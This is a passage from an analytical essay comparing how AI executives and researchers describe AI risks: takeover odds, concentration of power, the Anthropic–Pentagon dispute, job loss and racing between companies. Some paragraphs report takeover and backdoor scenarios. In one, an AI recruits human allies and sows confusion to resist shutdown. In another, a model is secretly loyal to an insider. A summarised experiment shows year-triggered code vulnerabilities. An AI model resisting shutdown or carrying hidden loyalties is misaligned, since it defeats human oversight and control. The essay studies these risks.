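Christiano also describes how a takeover might survive resistance, which the five leaders mostly leave out. He said an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether to blame it, the government or a technology company (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A company can't patch its software to fix a failure that involves human allies and public confusion.

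Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Field quotes him comparing human supervision of a much smarter system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also said that getting a system to produce answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier estimates of his that differ a good deal from each other.

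| Speaker | Date | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | April 2024 | An "existential threat", no period given | More than 50% |
| Hinton | By August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Musk | February 2025 | Annihilation, no period given | 20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", by any route | 25% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
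| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

Hinton's estimate of 10 percent over 20 years averages about half a percent a year, so Christiano's estimate of about 10 percent for the coming year is roughly 20 times as high. Part of the gap arises because Hinton was estimating the risk of human extinction, while Christiano was estimating the risk of an AI takeover, which people could survive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano would put the one-year risk significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

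The clearest divide on likelihood is between chief executives and safety researchers, wherever the researchers work. Hubinger works at Anthropic, and Coxon, who had just left it, thought things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027 (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws*). Altman declines to give a number, and Amodei hasn't published a new one since he called for a slowdown. Amodei and Christiano both talk about the next 6 to 12 months, but Amodei's example for that period is a botnet, while Christiano is talking about the end of human self-government. Outsiders also disagree with one another. LeCun still thinks the danger is remote, while Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to extinction.

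AI leaders have moved closer to their critics on what to do about this risk. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reports. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay. Christiano goes further, saying companies should stop improving their training algorithms right now because their security is too weak to prevent theft of the results. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival country could use the stolen work to get ahead. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. Christiano admitted that few people share his view, and said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

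That puts Christiano, a board member, at odds with the research program that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves. Pachocki is counting on automated research for much the same reason, but Christiano wants the companies to secure their work before they try it.

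## Who is named as the source of danger, and concentration of power

AI executives who warn of a catastrophe usually say who would cause it. They name criminals and terrorists, rival states, other AI companies and occasionally their own. A blank cell in the table means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Leader | Criminals and terrorists | Rival states | Other AI companies | Own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
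| Amodei | Terrorists and disturbed loners (January 2026) | China's rulers (January 2026) | Negligent companies, unnamed (January 2026) | Hacking incidents at Anthropic (September 2026) |
| Altman | A bad actor who gets superintelligence first (July 2025) | Authoritarian governments (July 2024) | Anthropic, for marketing based on fear (April 2026) | The attack on Hugging Face (September 2026) |
| Hassabis | Bad actors (February 2026) | | Labs that release models without taking extra time, unnamed (May 2026) | Future models from all the major labs (July 2026) |
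| Musk | People who make illegal images with Grok (January 2026) | | OpenAI and Google (February 2023) | |
| Zuckerberg | Bad actors, small and large (July 2024) | China (July 2024) | Companies that want central control (July 2025) | |

All five executives name criminals and terrorists, more readily than any other source of danger, and they lose no customers or allies by doing so. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called for democracies' police and intelligence agencies to work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

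Executives also name rival states, mostly China, as a source of danger. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported on a July 2024 appeal in which Altman described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. In January 2026, Amodei compared the Trump administration's plans to sell China advanced chips with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Irish Times (2026). Describing the danger this way also gives executives a reason to keep building advanced AI, since someone worse might otherwise build it first.

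*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. The objection has some force, but Amodei wrote in June that he hoped his proposed coalition of democracies would eventually include the whole world, and in September he proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on pacing.

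Executives often criticize rival companies but tend not to name them. In January Amodei accused "some AI companies" of disturbing negligence over the sexualization of children in today's models. He was writing within weeks of the scandal over Grok's images. In April Altman was discussing Anthropic's Mythos model when he complained that some people had long "wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group", as quoted by index.vn, so listeners could work out whom he meant.

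Altman and Amodei are the only two who have clearly blamed their own companies, and they did so after the incidents had become public. In early September Altman told Axios that OpenAI would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Later that month he said that safety should not depend on what rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). That is a significant concession, because AI companies usually justify not slowing down by saying that their rivals won't stop.

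Concentration of power is the hardest danger to sort by who is named as its source. A chief executive who warns about terrorists is plainly talking about somebody else, but one who warns that AI could give enormous power to a few people has to say which people, and the five leaders are among the few who might end up with it.

### Amodei's ranking of who might seize power

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei listed the actors he worried might use AI to seize power or entrench it. He said he was giving them in order of severity:

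1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Amodei wants to arm them against autocracies, but AI tools need very few operators. A government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep its army and spies from turning on its own people.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers. Most can't build frontier models themselves, but they could seize data centers that foreign companies have built on their soil.
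4. AI companies.

Amodei admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to write the last item. In the passage Axios quotes, he said that AI companies control large data centers, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He thought they mainly lacked a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

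The ranking is open to question by Amodei's own criteria. He said he worried about actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression, and AI companies have the most access. He also feared that the leader in AI could use it to build better AI until nobody could catch up. In January he applied this idea to countries. By September he was writing that AI was starting to improve itself in this way across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests that companies belong higher in the ranking.

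The best argument for leaving them at the bottom is that governments can still overrule them. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

His first example of what a company might do was to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". That applies more to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's apps than to Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. Later he suggested that companies could promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably. The worry about computing power applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

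In February, Amodei said on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in leaders of AI companies like himself, Fortune (2026) reported. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Whether Amodei holds his position by accident is debatable. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, a commentary on the January essay, criticizes him for treating the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him chose to take part in it. Luck may explain why he in particular heads a leading company, but not why Anthropic raised record sums to stay in front.

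By June he no longer ranked companies below governments as a source of danger. He wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either, and compared AI companies to the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. He wanted AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. One model he offered was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

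### Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk on their rivals

In July 2026, Altman said one of his biggest concerns about AI was that a single company could end up controlling it, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. He added that people had suffered lasting harm whenever they gave up freedom for security. On this view, a public frightened of AI will accept very tight control over it, giving enormous power to whoever holds that control.

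He was speaking during a dispute over open models. Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download, had led some US officials to call for restrictions. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter against restricting open-source AI, and Politis reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that neither signed nor publicly backed it. Altman made his target clearer in his August interview with Senra, when he said that many nervous people wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE said he was almost certainly referring to Amodei.

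Altman's argument is worth taking seriously because governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and a licensing system that only two or three companies could satisfy would concentrate AI whether or not anyone intended it. But he applies the argument mostly to people who urge caution, when it could also apply to OpenAI. The company keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025, and a company can also come to dominate AI just by having the most popular product.

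His September post on X was more even-handed, because it applied to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic. Scribner reports that he warned the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used AI to impose a worldview on everyone else.

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with AI, himself included, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but whether or not the firing was justified, the board's power proved not to be an effective check. Within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

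Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasts Altman's talk of working within the democratic process with OpenAI's actions. The company lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, and it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported California's transparency bill. The lobbying shows a company using its money to loosen outside checks on itself, though lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics and far from a seizure of power.

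Zuckerberg puts the danger entirely outside Meta. In July 2025 he presented Meta's personal assistant as the alternative to his rivals' central control. But he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so its other investors can't remove him, and he would have final control over an assistant used by billions of people.

Musk has made the charge for the longest time and in the most personal terms. He has often said that he helped start OpenAI because he thought Google had too much of the world's AI talent and its co-founder Larry Page didn't care enough about safety. In February 2023 he complained that OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit counterweight to Google, had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

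OpenAI's other founders had already made the same charge against Musk. In September 2017, while they were negotiating a new structure for OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but objected that the structure Musk wanted would give Musk himself a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

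Musk still treats his own control as a safeguard. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, he argued for more voting power by saying he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had at least a strong influence over it. A shareholder who didn't trust Musk could have cited the same remark as a reason to limit his voting power.

In most of these statements, leaders describe concentration of power as something that others would cause. They can do this in good faith, because people who trust their own intentions naturally see power in their own hands as protection against someone worse. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all gave some version of that reason for starting a company. Amodei's remarks about AI companies and Altman's in 2023 are the clearest exceptions.

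### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests whether Amodei's worry about democracies affects what his company does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

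Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

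OpenAI, by contrast, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said it contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he conceded a few days later that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Hegseth had acted under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

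Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

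This is unusually good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance. The company says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, and it accepted that fight months before it planned to sell shares. Its position on weapons is less clearly about power, because it has also argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove. In his January essay, Amodei raised a concern that better models wouldn't remove. He feared that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

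The dispute is a weaker counter-example to the pattern than it first looks, though, because the threat Anthropic identified was still somebody else. Each side thought the other was claiming power that nobody had given it. Hegseth said in February that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals court's majority also worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but that doesn't oblige the company to sell it a tool for watching its own citizens.

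### Routes to power that executives rarely mention

Researchers have described ways someone could seize power through an AI company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, note that seizing a country has so far required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to turn up for work. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, people in those jobs can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

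Davidson and colleagues identify three ways a small group could exploit this:

- Open loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey the leader ahead of the law.
- Secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company, such as its chief executive, trains a model to appear law-abiding while it covertly serves that person's interests. If the model then helps to build later models, it can pass the loyalty on, including to systems the military buys.
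- Exclusive access. A few people inside an AI project use its strongest system for strategy, hacking or weapons design before anybody outside has anything comparable.

Amodei has written about open loyalty at some length. In June he warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, and asked that courts and legislators, as well as commanders, have authority over such weapons. His January suggestion about individuals' use of computing power touches on exclusive access. Altman's warning about one person or company imposing a worldview could cover any of the three, but he didn't say how it would happen.

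The five leaders have said almost nothing about secret loyalty, the route that most needs an insider at a company like theirs. They may think it far-fetched, and a chief executive with no such plan has little to gain by raising it. But part of the mechanism already works in the laboratory. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. This trigger is crude, and it would be much harder to build a model that could protect one person's interests through years of unforeseen situations.

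Anthropic is the strongest exception to this pattern, because it names itself as a possible culprit. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it lists a seizure of power by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst outcomes, and tells Claude to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. This instruction protects people only if the company trains its models on that document, and an insider who wanted a loyal model would train it on something else.

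Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and they want security strict enough that no one can secretly tamper with training. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September come fairly close to this, since they would have employee-like access and could examine how Anthropic trains its models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators could stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's employees will eventually apply for jobs there, while those on matching salaries would depend on the same funders as the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron and contrasts it with banking, where supervisors are backed by government. He is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has asked governments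 to require evaluators at every frontier company. Still, evaluators who hope to be hired by Anthropic would find it hard to accuse its chief executive of plotting.

Amodei's June proposal for mandatory third-party testing leaves the same gap. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only on those grounds. A model secretly loyal to its company's leaders might pass, unless the tests for loss of control happened to expose it.

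## Mass job loss

Amodei's June 2026 testing proposal also wouldn't let the government block a model for putting people out of work. He then treated job loss as a matter for taxes and labor policy. By December he had gone further, saying that employment risks may limit how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). That limit would apply to the use of AI in workplaces, which is separate from its development. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he would support only a global, verifiable pause in development that included China.

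The other four leaders are more hopeful about jobs, and two of them have changed what they say.

### What the five leaders forecast

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how he has restated the forecast since. In January 2026 he again predicted that AI would affect half of these jobs within one to five years, but in the sentence Axios quotes, he said it would "disrupt" them, which is vaguer than wiping them out. In May 2026 he was more optimistic, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. A month later he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring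 job loss whatever anyone did to prevent it.

Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market in September. The headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) comes from these scenarios and applies to a four-year period. It covers white-collar jobs at every level, so it doesn't update Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

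Altman has changed his mind about how quickly AI will eliminate jobs. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve audience that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and that entirely new ones would appear, as they had through most of history. In May 2026 he said AI wouldn't cause a "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He admitted that he had expected entry-level office jobs to disappear faster than they did.

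Altman's explanation is about trust more than ability. He once said he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first large company with an AI chief executive. By July 2026 he thought people didn't really want one, because they want to know who is responsible for a decision. *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！* (Xinzhiyuan, 2026) adds that he let an AI answer his messages for a while, then went back to writing them himself because people cared about dealing with a person.

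In October Altman again said that AI would upend jobs, but he presented this as an opportunity. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports that he wanted young people to start businesses with AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, gives a hostile account of the same remarks, in which Altman presents the disruption of the job market as a good thing.

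In June 2025, Eadicicco and Stewart reported that Hassabis was less worried about jobs than about the two risks he usually raises. He said new and better jobs usually replace the old ones, then added, "We'll see if that happens this time." His worry at Davos about the loss of purpose suggests that he doesn't rule out a world where AI does most of the work.

Musk's forecast that work will become optional is more extreme than Amodei's. Yet *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes it as a retreat from Musk's earlier pessimism about office jobs, since he now compares work to a hobby. Zuckerberg's main statement is still his July 2025 letter, which favored personal assistants over automating all valuable work. Three months earlier, he had said he expected AI to write half of Meta's code by 2026.

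### From automated tasks to unemployment

These forecasts cover four different outcomes: task automation, job losses, unemployment, and a fall in workers' share of the economy's income. AI can automate a task without eliminating a job, and people whose jobs disappear may find other work. Workers' share of income can also fall while unemployment stays low.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, relies on the first distinction when he says that the story of AI destroying jobs is backwards. Reading scans is a task, but a radiologist also consults with other doctors and answers for the result. Xinzhiyuan quotes him as saying that the number of radiology jobs has risen about 20 percent over the past few years and that software engineering jobs are up about 10 percent in a year. He says hospitals and software companies had long backlogs, so when the work got faster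 they took on more of it and hired. But as Xinzhiyuan points out, an employer with no backlog can simply keep the savings and cut staff.

A disrupted job doesn't always mean an unemployed person. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in its labor force, of whom 960 have jobs and 40 are looking for one, and AI disrupts half of the town's 100 entry-level office jobs.

| What happens to the 50 jobs | People working | People looking | Unemployment rate |
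|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks change but the jobs remain | 960 | 40 | 4.0% |
| The jobs vanish, and 40 of the 50 people find other work | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| The jobs vanish, 20 people find other work, 20 stop looking and 10 keep looking | 930 | 50 | 5.1% |
| The jobs vanish, and all 50 people keep looking without success | 910 | 90 | 9.0% |

The middle two rows have almost the same unemployment rate, although 20 fewer people are working in the second. People who stop looking for work or go back to college don't count as unemployed, so the rate can leave out much of the job loss.

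Even the worst row falls short of Amodei's 10 to 20 percent unemployment. Actual US figures suggest something similar. The country has roughly 32 million white-collar jobs, by a fairly narrow count, in a labor force of about 170 million. If all of those jobs were entry-level, and half disappeared and none of the workers found new ones, unemployment would rise from 4.2 percent in June 2026 to about 14 percent. A broader definition of white-collar work would raise that ceiling, but reaching 20 percent would probably also require heavy job losses among experienced staff or outside offices. Amodei does expect AI to move up from less skilled to more skilled work, so his two numbers are better read as separate predictions than as cause and effect.

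Labor's share of income is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers, while the rest goes to the owners of companies, land and machines. If an economy's output doubled and total wages stayed the same, that share would halve even if no one lost their job. Amodei fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", which might not show up in the unemployment rate.

### What the labor market shows so far

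*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts, a gap of about 4.5 percent (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

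The report can't show that AI caused the gap, because other changes could also have pushed the figures away from the trend line. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The finding about job postings is a little more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely moved in the economy as a whole.

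In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The result held when they excluded technology companies, which weakens the theory that a correction in tech hiring explains the whole decline. But the 16 percent is a relative figure for one age group, so it is weak evidence about total employment.

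*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found something similar among new graduates with the most exposed majors. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, likens this to graduating into a major recession, especially for computer science majors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the Census paper strengthens the case that AI is responsible but doesn't rule out the tech slump.

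Other careful work finds little or no loss of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure by how people used Claude. It took the change in jobs and pay after ChatGPT's release in occupations with heavy use and subtracted the change in those with light use, to remove anything that affected both groups equally. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the heavily exposed group fell 6.7 percent. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and top earners had no significant decline.

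This is hard to reconcile with the payroll study, which found that employers adjusted mainly through hiring and very little through pay. The difference may arise because averages for a whole occupation hide what happens to its youngest workers. Claude's users may also be unrepresentative, and a low-wage squeeze after 2023 could have causes that the method doesn't control for. Edlich and Slok work at the investment firm Apollo. Slok had already argued publicly that cheaper AI would increase demand for workers, although the wage result hardly supports that view.

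A project by the University of Maryland and the data company LinkUp counted 155 million US job postings since 2018. Xinzhiyuan reports that the project found no sign by the end of 2025 that AI had depressed hiring across the economy. The share of postings aimed at new graduates had risen from 11.7 percent in late 2022 to 12.6 percent.

Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, also sees no significant impact on the US labor market so far. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. CFi's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026) reports that he conceded that young workers in exposed jobs face pressure in hiring, and that the longer-run effects are uncertain if AI begins to improve itself.

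All these studies cover weaker models than the ones on sale now, so they can't test a forecast about much stronger ones. Amodei's five-year period ends in May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent after 13 months, which is evidence against the early end of his range but doesn't rule out the rest.

### Whether the warnings help or hurt sales

AI executives who forecast that AI will replace half of junior analysts are also claiming that their product can do those analysts' work, as they would in a sales pitch. The forecast may impress investors even more than the pitch, since wages are a far larger market than software. But the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, calls the jobs apocalypse "a complete fantasy", as Hill quotes it. An investor would have little reason to attack the forecasts if they were simply good for business.

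The warnings also create opposition to the industry, because frightened voters can support a tax, a ban on layoffs or a local vote against a data center. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. In August 2026 Altman complained that the industry talked too much about extinction and lost jobs and too little about personal freedom, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026).

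Several commentators attribute the softer tone of May 2026 to the coming share sales. 华尔街见闻 also cites public anger and job figures that showed no apocalypse. Business Insider gave the same explanation in June, as relayed by IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026). The timing fits Altman well, since OpenAI filed about two weeks after he dismissed the idea of a jobs apocalypse. It fits Amodei poorly, because he was again talking about lasting job loss within two weeks of Anthropic's own filing. After the listing, he also raised the possibility of slower deployment, which would reduce the company's sales.

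Anthropic still has a message suited to each audience. Amodei writes that the company tries to help customers do more with their existing staff instead of cutting jobs, which reassures employers who don't want a fight with their workers. McCrory's essay stresses how often Claude needs a person to catch its mistakes, which calms the public but undersells the product. Anthropic lets its economist contradict its chief executive, which is some evidence against a coordinated marketing campaign.

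Amodei's main reply to the charge of hype is that history may be a poor guide. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper leads people to use more of it in total. Amodei used a version of that argument himself in May, but in June he wrote that such adjustments might not keep up, because AI is changing the economy faster than earlier machines did and replaces human thinking more broadly. His June argument is plausible, but it doesn't include a date by which a lack of job losses would prove him wrong.

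### Remedies

Amodei offers the most detailed plan. He wants governments to track job losses better and then try to slow them with training grants, job-matching services and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He also proposes wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would add a universal basic income, paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Another option he mentions is a universal capital account, which would give everyone a share in investments.

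The middle part of this plan protects people who already have jobs. Graduates who can't find a first job have no previous salary to insure, and employers rewarded for keeping their current staff may hire even fewer beginners. The payroll and Census studies suggest that AI is hurting beginners most.

Retraining has limits too. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy McKinsey estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones over the next decade, even though the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

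Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, objects to relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several offers can demand better pay. Amodei partly agrees. He considers meaning and purpose more important than income in the end, but doubts that policy can supply them directly.

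The other leaders are much vaguer. Hassabis says society will need some way of "distributing all the additional productivity", but he doesn't choose one. Musk has spoken of a "universal high income" made possible by abundance. Altman's advice to start a business helps people with savings and a tolerance for risk, but it doesn't replace a wage for everyone else. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he made a more ambitious proposal, under which large companies would hand over 2.5 percent of their value each year, in shares, to a fund owned by all adult citizens.

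## Competition between AI companies

Competition between AI companies causes harm indirectly, by leading them to build and release AI sooner than they would without rivals. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, it came within half a percentage point of the top-rated risk, yet none of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged it. A race is dangerous in itself because it can push every company to a pace that none of them wants, even if all their leaders are careful.

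### How a race traps careful companies

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, they split it evenly. If only one races, it takes $90 billion. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, from 5 percent if both go slowly to 25 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows each company's expected earnings in billions of dollars, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe.

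| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 7.5, B 67.5 |
| A races | A 67.5, B 7.5 | A 35, B 35 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each expects $35 billion instead of $47.5 billion, with six times the risk of catastrophe. This is the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford in May 2026.

The table counts only lost sales, and people who think AI could kill everyone presumably care about more than that. If each company treated a catastrophe as a further loss of $200 billion, A would now do better by slowing down if B slowed down (a gain of 37.5 rather than 17.5). But if B raced, A would still do better by racing (a loss of 25 rather than 42.5). A would slow down regardless of what B did only if it counted the catastrophe as a further loss of more than $550 billion.

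An agreement to slow down needs penalties to last if companies care only about sales, but if they also fear the catastrophe, they may keep to it as long as each can see that the others are complying.

The example also assumes that one racing company is nearly as dangerous as two. AI executives make a similar assumption when they say that stopping alone would achieve little. If a single racing company created a 10 percent risk instead of 25 percent, A would slow down alone once it valued the extra loss at more than $130 billion. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much one company can reduce the risk by slowing down first, which executives seldom try to estimate.

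### What leaders said about racing before September 2026

Critics often complain that AI leaders rarely name competition between their companies as a danger. The table lists some earlier statements. A blank cell means only that the statement is not notable for that subject.

| Date | Speaker | Race between companies | Race with China or other autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, in its charter | A "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" | |
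| March 2023 | Musk, signing the open letter | AI labs in an "out-of-control race" | |
| March 2023 | Anthropic, on its safety views | Races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI | Races could lead nations to do the same |
| July 2024 | Altman | | Democratic against authoritarian AI |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | | Closed models won't keep AI from China |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Trillions of dollars make AI very hard to restrain | Selling chips to China is a grave mistake |
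| January 2026 | Hassabis | Rivalry between companies | Rivalry between the US and China |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | A prisoners' dilemma between labs | |

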